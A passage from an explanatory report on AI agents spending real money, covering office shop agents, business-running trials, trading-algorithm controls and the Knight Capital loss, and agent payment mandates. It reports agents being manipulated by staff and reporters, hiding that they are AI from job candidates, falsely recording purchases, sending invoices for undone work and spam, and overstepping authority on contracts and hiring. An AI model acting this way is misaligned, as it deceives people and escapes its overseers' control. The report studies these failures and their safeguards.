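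Procedures probably helped more than the first change of model. The happy hour agent was already running on Sonnet 4, so a newer model wasn't enough by itself. It is harder to tell how much Sonnet 4.5 added, because Anthropic doesn't report running the new model with the old tools or the old model with the new procedures.

Some of the remaining failures were legal. An engineer suggested agreeing now on a price for onions to be bought in January. Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, but stopped when another employee mentioned a 1958 law that bans onion futures. The $260 contract would have fit under almost any spending cap and could still have broken the law. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to employ people. Both times, a colleague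 intervened who happened to know the rule. Nothing in the system automatically stopped the agents from making contracts or hiring.

Staff could still manipulate Claudius. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to give the job back to Seymour Cash.

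### Two newsrooms try to break it

As Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, the company handed it to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tested the setups from both phases. They talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This was the project's closest thing to an outside test, and it went much worse than the profits in Anthropic's own offices had suggested.

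Before a Fortune conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's journalists tried Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent that had to buy supplies for attendees. Vendo refused to order firearms, marijuana or edible insects. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that it also rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that mentioned senior Fortune staff. Vendo then lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event, though the goods arrived just in time.

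Rejecting the forged letter is a sign of progress, since a fake Slack profile had fooled an earlier agent. The other refusals are less impressive, because Claudius had already turned down requests for forbidden goods in the first phase. Claudius's costly weakness was generosity, and Fortune doesn't report whether anyone tested Vendo for that.

### Project Deal: a market with random assignment

Anthropic ran an experiment with a much stronger design in December 2025 and published it the following April as *Project Deal* (2026). Sixty-nine employees each got $100 and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their AI agents then negotiated with each other on Slack for a week, and nobody could approve or stop a deal. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met to exchange the goods, and one man received the same model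 of snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs, including the real one, used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because chance decided who got which model, Anthropic could estimate how much the model mattered:

- People with Opus completed about two more deals on average.
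- For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.
- Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

Participants rated deals made by Opus and Haiku as equally fair, and Anthropic concluded that people with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Even if 70% of people preferred what Opus got them, a standard test on 28 people would fail to detect that preference nearly half the time.

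The comparison also came entirely from the two mixed runs, which never led to an exchange of goods. Participants didn't know this when they answered the survey, so it probably didn't distort their answers. But they were colleagues who had volunteered and had little reason to cheat. Anthropic warns that agents working for companies may face very different incentives, and says it wouldn't recommend using agents in the real world without human intervention.

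### Shops with human employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a public shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. Luna decided not to tell some job candidates that it was an AI, according to *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, daily.dev's summary of the company's launch post. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay.

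By September the balance had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist", though he also called Luna a decent manager. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup.

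Humans were more involved in the dismissal than that headline implies. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs staff told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

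An agent running on Google's Gemini had similar trouble with memory while managing a café in Stockholm. It arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating, but ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. Some of that spending covered setup costs, so the figures don't show what the café loses in a normal month. The agent also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

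### The models of late 2026

All these shops used models that were older or weaker than the best available in December 2026. Andon Labs tested three of the newest in a run that began on November 30. Each model started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. All 15 businesses lost money. The totals below add up the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

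| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending the least, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Few human founders would turn a profit in 77 hours either, so the result is weak evidence of whether these models can run a business. The models did keep most of their money, together losing about 18% of the $15,000.

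Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a looser trial in September that went worse. Seven models each got $300 and an unlocked computer, and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. An agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. One running on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. The agents earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. The $300 cap didn't limit what an agent could demand from other people. The ban on unsolicited messages in the Andon Labs trial was aimed at this kind of harm, but the two trials used different models, so the ban may not explain the whole difference.

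### How much the shops can prove

One year on, Petersson told Fortune that he didn't think humans could do much better than the vending agent, but no human shopkeeper had run the same fridge for the same customers. Anthropic could have made such a comparison cheaply by giving one of its sites to a person with the same tools and budget.

The customers attacked the agent constantly, which made the test harder than ordinary trade. But they did it for fun and stepped in when things went too far, for example by bringing up the onion law, which a real fraudster would not have done. Andon Labs accepts that these customers made its trials less realistic.

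The profit figures are hard to interpret mainly because the agents had human help. Anthropic says they still needed "a great deal of human support", both to move goods and to get out of trouble with customers. In their accounts of the office shops, neither company reports how often staff rescued an agent or refused a purchase. A log of these interventions would let readers estimate how much the agent would have lost without help.

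Both companies also have a stake in the results. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, although it published embarrassing failures and let journalists attack the system. Andon Labs wants to build organisations that run without human decision-makers. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of Y Combinator, one of its investors, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Yet in Andon Labs' own 2025 trials, a human at the final purchasing step stopped the $5 MacBooks. In September 2026 the company announced that it would open its platform for AI-run companies to outsiders, starting with a waitlist.

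The shops were a good way to discover problems. Andon Labs already had a simulated vending business, but Anthropic says simulations are limited in how well they can predict agents' behavior. The fake Slack profile worked by exploiting the software around the model, which a test of the model alone would not have included. Luna's forgotten attendance policy was discovered only after months of operation with a real employee. A regulator could use such cases to decide which actions need a hard stop, starting with contracts, hiring and invoices.

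## Trading algorithms: limits set before launch, and the Knight Capital loss

A trading algorithm is a program that decides at least part of an order to buy or sell, such as its price, size or timing. Traders used these programs to spend real money long before anyone had an AI agent run a shop. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and are much simpler than the agents in Anthropic's office, but they are the oldest large precedent for software with limited authority.

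Trading algorithms place orders too quickly for people to approve each one. The US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted its main rule on the subject in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which said that algorithms could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. At that rate, a malfunctioning algorithm that kept ordering 300 shares at $20 each would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if staff took two minutes to notice. Reviewing the orders afterwards would be too late to stop them. US and European regulators therefore required firms to set limits in advance and have software check every order against them.

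### The European rules: test, launch small, check every order

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies throughout a trading algorithm's life. A firm must first test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates correctly with each exchange. A person chosen by senior management must then authorise the launch.

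The next step, "controlled deployment", closely resembles a bounded live pilot. Before launch, the firm must set limits on four things:

- the number of financial instruments, such as shares or bonds, that the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions it can build up, meaning how much it can own or owe
- the number of trading venues it can send orders to

The regulation's preamble calls for these limits to be "cautious" and for closer monitoring than usual, even when an algorithm has already worked well on another exchange, because success in one market is only limited evidence that it will work in another.

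Unlike a well-designed pilot, controlled deployment has no required length, and the algorithm does not have to pass a test before the firm raises the limits. The regulation also lets firms set the limits themselves, with good reason, since a limit that is cautious for a large bank could bankrupt a small trading company. But a firm could choose generous limits and raise them a day later. The main obstacle to doing so is a requirement that someone review any material change to the live system beforehand.

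After launch, software must check each order before it reaches the exchange. Price collars block orders too far from set prices, and other limits cap an order's value, its volume and the number of messages the firm sends. An execution throttle disables the system after a strategy has repeated a preset number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm can override a block only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after risk management staff have verified the override and a designated person has authorised it.

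The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor trading in real time, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem. An algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second would send 5,000 in that time, so the alerts help find faults but the pre-trade checks have to contain the damage.

Firms must also have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. To use it selectively, they have to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. The function can't reverse completed trades, so a firm still owns any shares it bought before using it.

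### The American rule

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Before the rule, some brokers let customers use this access without any checks on their orders, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC found that some brokers simply trusted customers who said they had their own controls.

*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to reject any order that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker has to control these checks itself, so a customer can't loosen its own limits. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the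 system complies with the rule.

Unlike the EU regulation, the rule doesn't explicitly require testing or a limited launch. It relies on checks on orders before they leave the broker, and on a general duty to manage the risks of market access. The SEC later interpreted that duty to cover how brokers install new software.

Brokers objected mainly to the cost. The SEC estimated that 1,375 firms would together spend about $114 million in the first year, or roughly $83,000 each, and almost as much in each later year. Some commenters expected to pay from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year for technology alone. Others warned that the rule would drive out small firms. The SEC conceded that the rule might reduce competition among small brokers, but judged that ending unchecked access justified that risk.

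### One order, check by check

Suppose a firm wants to buy 6,000 shares at €15 each, or €90,000 in total. A newly launched algorithm splits this "parent" order into 12 "child" orders of 500 shares, so as not to move the price. After the twelfth, a bug makes it lose count and send a thirteenth. The limits and amounts here are invented:

| Check | Limit | Twelfth order | Faulty thirteenth order |
|---|---|---|---|
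| Stock and exchange | Five stocks, one exchange | Passes | Passes |
| Price | Within 2% of €15 | €15, passes | €15, passes |
| Size of the order | 1,000 shares | 500, passes | 500, passes |
| Value of the order | €10,000 | €7,500, passes | €7,500, passes |
| Running total for the parent order | 6,000 shares | 6,000, passes | 6,500, blocked |
| Total position | €100,000 | €90,000, passes | €97,500, passes |

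Only the running total catches the fault immediately. Without it, the position limit would block the fourteenth order, because that order would bring the total to €105,000. If that limit were missing too, an execution throttle set at 200 child orders would stop the algorithm after €1.5 million. The checks on single orders would never stop it, because each faulty order looks exactly like a good one.

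The running total has to include orders as soon as the firm sends them, as the EU regulation requires for its pre-trade limits. If it counted only completed purchases, a fast algorithm could send hundreds of extra orders before the exchange confirmed the first.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker responsible for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against Knight, gives the fullest official account of how the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

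The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a program for small investors' orders that day. The SEC had approved the program as a 12-month pilot, with an exemption from one of its trading rules. To take part, Knight wrote new code for SMARS, the router that split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent those to exchanges.

The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the order was filled.

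On July 27 Knight began installing the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing staff about a SMARS error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

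After the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, and the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were filled but didn't send that information to SMARS.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly work out where it came from because the account held trades from several sources, including trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the problem while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

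In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold in 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about four times what the SEC had expected the whole industry to spend on complying with the market access rule in its first year.

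Knight's trading also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. A cap on Knight's losses would have protected other investors only indirectly, by stopping its trading sooner.

### The limits that would have stopped it

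One of Knight's limits kept orders within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. A cap on the size of each order wouldn't have helped, because the average trade was for about 100 shares and lost about $115.

The SEC notes that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. A control that kept a running total would have blocked the first child order that exceeded what the customer had asked for.

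A limit on the total position would have been the next best safeguard. Knight had set one of $2 million on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring screen couldn't stop trading, raised no alarm and lagged when volumes were high. It also didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them.

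In the earlier formula for the largest possible loss, the loss per action, *c*, was small. But *n*, the number of actions before someone intervened, ran into the millions, and nothing enforced the budget *B*.

The automatic limit didn't have to be as tight as $2 million. A higher limit would have been less likely to halt legitimate trading, and for a broker of Knight's size a false alarm could inconvenience many customers. A limit of $200 million would still have stopped the router in less than a minute and a half at the average rate. If Knight had lost the same proportion of a $200 million position, it would have lost about $14 million.

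### Why the staged rollout did not help

Knight installed the code in stages, which is usually sensible, but the early stages couldn't show whether it worked because there were no orders from the exchange's program to handle until the program started on August 1. All eight servers received those orders that same morning.

The rollout also relied on the usually safe assumption that a server without the update would keep working as before. Reusing the flag made that false. The old software mishandled orders that the new software processed correctly, so the one server left out of the update caused the failure. Undoing the update, normally the first thing to try in an emergency, made matters worse for the same reason.

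The SEC concluded that a simple written procedure for double-checking the installation could have caught the missed server. Such a procedure would address only this particular mistake. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. A limit on all orders leaving the firm would apply no matter which program failed.

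Even Europe's controlled deployment might not have helped if Knight had applied it only to the new code, because the damage came from old code that nobody was launching. The limits have to cover the whole system that sends orders to the market, including software that everyone believes is switched off.

The market access rule had been fully in force since November 30, 2011, and Knight believed it was complying. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certification, which, because of a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. A regulator relying on that certification would have learned very little about SMARS. In October 2013 the SEC announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first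 enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### How supervisors apply the rules to AI

European and American supervisors have mostly extended these rules to AI instead of writing new ones. The UK kept the EU regulation after Brexit, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checked how ten firms that trade with their own money were following it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes slow, phased launches in which firms send small pilot trades to the live market and examine them closely. Many firms reviewed an established algorithm as if it were new before using it in another market. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and at many firms an order that failed a check couldn't leave the internal gateway.

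The weaknesses were mostly gaps in people's understanding. Some compliance staff didn't know the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. Firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the suppliers had developed them. A firm that builds its trading system on another company's AI model could easily have the same problem.

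The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), addresses AI directly. It starts from the principle that an algorithm must be testable and controllable. It says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component or adjusting risk thresholds. This partly fills the gap in the controlled-deployment rule, although ESMA (2026) described the briefing as non-binding. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a materially different system that nobody has tested, which is a technical form of scope creep.

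Some of the briefing's other points would have applied at Knight. ESMA expects firms to check the cumulative total of child orders to prevent loops. It distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader, from hard blocks, which traders can't override on their own, even by splitting the order. It also asks firms to allow for trading signals from generative AI when they set pre-trade limits.

ESMA gives less weight to human approval than Utah did when it defended its prescribing pilot. If a computer sets any part of an order, such as its timing or quantity, ESMA generally treats the trading as algorithmic even if a trader approves the order before it goes out, so a firm can't avoid the rules by adding an approval step. Most of the protection comes from these trading rules, because the EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though its list of high-risk uses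 is reviewed every year.

In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, takes a similar but less specific approach. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) reminds brokers that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. It warns that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended and take so many steps that nobody can explain the result. It suggests that firms consider where to require human oversight and how to track and restrict an agent's actions, but attaches no numerical limits or launch procedure to these suggestions.

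In January 2026, FINRA asked brokers how they were approaching AI agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). By December, it wanted firms to tighten their controls on AI, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026). Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC for its views on agents that trade for ordinary investors. The lawmakers asked about brokers' responsibilities and the accountability of AI developers, which the market access rule, written for brokers, doesn't settle.

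### Agents without an order form

The trading rules work because an order contains only a few entries: the security, the quantity, the price, the venue, and whether to buy or sell. Software can compare each entry with a limit in a fraction of a second. A firm can therefore stop an algorithm from buying more than €100,000 of shares without trusting it or understanding how it chooses trades.

An agent built on a language model has no fixed list of possible actions once it can write emails or browse the web. FINRA defines AI agents as systems that pursue goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". A price collar would not have caught the shop agent that offered someone a job below the minimum wage, because the problem was in the meaning of a sentence. Duplicate promises are also harder to detect than duplicate share orders, because an agent can word the same promise differently for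 each customer.

Testing is also less conclusive for a language model than for a conventional algorithm, which usually produces the same orders each time a firm replays a day of market data through it. A language model may answer the same request differently the second time, and the range of requests it could receive is practically endless. ESMA's demand that an algorithm be testable is therefore harder to meet, even if the model behaves well in every test the firm runs.

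One solution is to make the agent use a form, as DX Terminal Pro did by having each agent choose to buy, sell or observe. Language-model traders can then work under most of the existing limits, as long as they have no other access to the outside world. But the agent loses much of the flexibility that made it attractive, and there may be no suitable form for work such as negotiating with suppliers.

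The cancel-all function is hard to transfer too. A firm can withdraw an order that is still waiting on an exchange, but an email takes effect as soon as someone reads it. Even when cancellation comes too late, a trader can usually sell the unwanted shares and take a financial loss, as Knight did, while a patient who has taken the wrong medicine has no such option. A pilot outside finance can create a similar pause by holding an agent's messages or purchases for a few minutes before releasing them, but this helps only if a person or a reliable check can recognise the bad ones in time.

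## AI agents that trade and pay with real money

DX Terminal Pro was a large live trial of a language model trading under fixed limits, with 3,505 AI agents. The company behind it, DXRG (2026), announced a launch date of February 24, 2026. The agents traded memecoins, tokens whose prices depend mostly on how much attention they attract. Owners paid in ether (ETH), a major cryptocurrency, and the organisers periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value.

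Over 21 days, the software consulted the model about 7.5 million times. According to Barton and colleagues, this led to roughly 300,000 actions on the blockchain, the public ledger that records the trades, and about $20 million in trading volume, an average of about $67 per action. Volume counts the same money every time it changes hands, so it doesn't show how much was at risk. In the first days, DXRG reported deposits of more than $6.1 million from over 1,500 traders. Fees took 2.3% of every trade, or about $460,000 in total on $20 million.

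### How an instruction became a trade

Owners couldn't pick trades themselves. They set five sliders (trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification) and could write strategies in plain language, each with a priority and an expiry date.

An owner could write a strategy such as "sell half of any token that gains 40%" and mark it as high priority. About every five minutes, software put the owner's strategies and slider settings into a prompt, along with market prices, the agent's holdings and its recent decisions. The model, a version of Qwen3, had to choose one action, to buy, sell or observe. If a token had gained 40%, the model should have proposed a sale, because a high-priority strategy could override the sliders.

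Software outside the model then checked each trade, and neither the strategy nor the model could override these checks. The software confirmed that the token was one of the 12 allowed, that the agent had enough funds, and that the trade stayed within limits on trade size, the agent's total position and slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained). Only trades that passed went to the exchange.

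### What the limits blocked

These checks rejected garbled answers, impossible trades and trades over a limit before any money moved. Barton and colleagues counted the rejections separately but don't report how many there were. That number would show whether the limits stopped bad trades regularly or hardly ever.

Some of the limits could also be very loose. An owner could set the maximum trade anywhere from 5% to 100% of the available ETH, and the slippage tolerance anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. The size limit applied to each trade and not to the total. Even at the strictest setting, an agent that kept buying with 5% of its remaining ETH would spend half of what it started with in 14 purchases, or about an hour, unless a position limit stopped it. The owner's firmest protection was that the agent couldn't withdraw money or spend more than the account held.

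The 99.9% settlement rate would mean about 300 failures among 300,000 trades. It excludes rejected trades and does not measure whether a trade made money. In a separate internal test, better prompts and checks raised the share of correctly constructed trades from 96% to, again, 99.9%. That test used a Claude model, not the Qwen model that handled the owners' money.

### Failures found before launch

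The team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks of testing. In one early version, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that the agents had made up, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". After the team removed legal-sounding wording and told the agents that their past decisions were not precedents, the share fell to 3%.

The agents also treated loose guidance as exact targets. When the team gave them rough figures for how often to hold back, agents on the highest activity setting traded less than agents two settings lower. Some agents told to "allocate up to 33%" aimed for exactly a third and kept rebalancing to reach it. The team fixed the activity setting by replacing the numbers with comparisons.

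The order of information in the prompt also mattered. When the sentence about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph, agents mentioned the fee in 3% of their explanations. After the team moved it to the first paragraph, agents mentioned it in 74%, and many stopped trading because of it. The team counted this as a failure and rewrote the section to compare the fee with typical daily price moves. Some owners might have preferred the cautious version, since buying and then selling a token cost about 4.5% in fees. In its tests, the team measured how much the agents traded and how well they followed their settings, but not whether they made money.

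Several of these figures also rely on another AI model's reading of the agents' explanations, and those explanations may not give the real reason for a trade. In a related test with swapped token names, models chose tokens named after animals more often than other tokens, even when their explanations cited market data.

### What happened in the live run

Barton and colleagues kept the model, prompt template and checks unchanged for all 21 days. This makes the results easier to interpret than those of Anthropic's shops, where staff kept stepping in.

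The sliders worked broadly as intended. Agents on the highest activity setting traded in 16.8% of cycles, compared with 2.8% on the lowest.

The most worrying behavior was herding. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. They couldn't communicate, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. The team also counted 3,878 sell cascades, or about 185 a day, in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes.

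Barton and colleagues suspect that the shared model and prompt made the herding worse, but they don't isolate a cause, and human traders herd too. They report that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. But a period meets that test if it has even one trade in the opposite direction, so the figure doesn't rule out herding. Limits on individual agents can't prevent herding, because each agent may be making a small, permitted trade.

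The paper gives no overall figure for profit or loss. The most successful group of active owners was the 87 people who used the sliders and strategy page but never the chat. Only 41% of them made a profit after fees, so most owners in every active group failed to make money. Owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, were profitable 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to do well. The instructions were not assigned at random, so the owners who gave specific ones may also have been better traders.

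### Alpha Arena: six models, one account each

DX Terminal Pro used a single model, so it can't show whether another would have traded better. Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1, tried to compare models directly. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how Nof1 gave each model $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, with no human intervention. Nof1 wanted to find out whether a language model could trade systematically with little guidance.

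The first season ran from October 18 to November 3, 2025. These are the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

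Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. ForkLog adds that the contest's website showed even worse results.

The table is not necessarily a ranking of skill, because six accounts trading at random would also have produced a winner. DeepSeek had led at one point, so a different closing date could have changed the order. Bitcoin Magazine argued during the season that the contest would have to run for a long time, and others would have to replicate it with real money, before anyone could distinguish the results from luck.

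The six results have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of about 34 percentage points, and Qwen beat DeepSeek by 17. If that spread were all luck, by a rough calculation Nof1 would need about 60 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 17-point advantage. Doing 60 16-day runs one after another would take more than two and a half years, and by then the models would be obsolete. Running 60 accounts at once would be faster, but they would all depend on the same 16 days of prices.

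The contest is stronger evidence that these models were risky than that any one was better than another. Four of the six lost more than 40% of their money in 16 days. Nof1 launched another round, season 1.5, on November 19, 2025. Struct listed a prediction market on the winner, and 199 traders took part.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

Most people who give an agent money will probably want it to buy groceries or tickets rather than trade memecoins. A shopping agent needs to buy a much wider range of things than 12 tokens, so a list of permitted purchases won't work. Payment companies are turning to mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised.

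Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one of the main designs. One of the examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The user will be away when the agent buys them, so the purchase works like this:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user approves this on a screen run by ordinary software, not by an AI model, and confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint.
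2. The user signs an "open" mandate containing the conditions. According to Eco, these can include the permitted sellers and items, a budget and a range of dates. The mandate also contains the agent's public key, which ties it to that agent.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the seller signs a description of the order. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase.
4. The seller checks the order against the user's conditions. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment, as does the card network where one is involved. Any mismatch stops the purchase.

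AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary code to do all the checking. It recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which protects users who forget to cancel one. It also forbids the agent to try another open mandate until a seller or payment company has rejected the previous one. That rule works only if the agent follows it, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies checking payments would also need to watch for reuse.

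A mandate that lists the permitted items can rule out purchases that a spending cap would allow. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent can stay within a company card's limit and still exceed its authority to buy. For example, an agent given $500 for printer paper could spend $400 on headphones and remain under the cap.

### Did the agent buy what the user meant?

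A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent bought what the user wanted. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the AI company has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

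AP2 handles this case well, because a shop that follows the protocol has to refuse an order without a valid mandate. It is harder to deal with a user who signs a mandate that doesn't capture what they meant. Software can check that two tickets cost less than $1,000, but it can't check "close to the main stage" unless someone turns that into a list of seats. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, so the signed record begins after the step where a misunderstanding is most likely. A shopping agent could also repeat the DX Terminal Pro agents' mistake by treating a $1,000 ceiling as a target, and its order would still pass every check.

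Supporters of mandates can reply that users can correct the agent when it repeats their request back to them. An unsure seller can also make the user return and confirm the request, and the ceiling limits the loss from any misunderstanding that remains. This is a good answer for small purchases, but it depends on people reading what they approve. Asking them to confirm more often would also remove much of the convenience.

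Luitel suggests keeping the user's original words with the signed version, so that an investigator can compare the two. DX Terminal Pro kept such a record, but one operator ran the whole system. An ordinary purchase involves several companies, and each would have to link its records to the others'. Luitel notes that a bill in the US Senate wouldn't expressly require this. Even with linked records, someone has to decide who bears the loss. AP2 provides evidence for a dispute but leaves that decision to others.

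### India's pilot and its 10,000-rupee cap

In October 2025, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) started a pilot with OpenAI and the payment company Razorpay that let people shop through ChatGPT and pay over the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). NPCI runs UPI, a national network that handled 24.51 billion transactions in August 2026. Business Today (2025) reported that Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank took part and that the grocer BigBasket was one of the first sellers. A user could ask for the ingredients of a Thai curry for four, choose from the products ChatGPT found and have it pay. Users could track payments in real time and withdraw the agent's permission instantly.

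The pilot used a UPI feature called Reserve Pay, which sets money aside for several later payments. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UPI Meets ChatGPT in India's Agentic Payments Pilot* says users can reserve the money for a particular seller. Banks limit each reserve to 10,000 rupees (about $105) and 90 days, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Allow AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*. If an agent misused one reserve, the customer could lose at most about $105, but a customer with several reserves could lose more.

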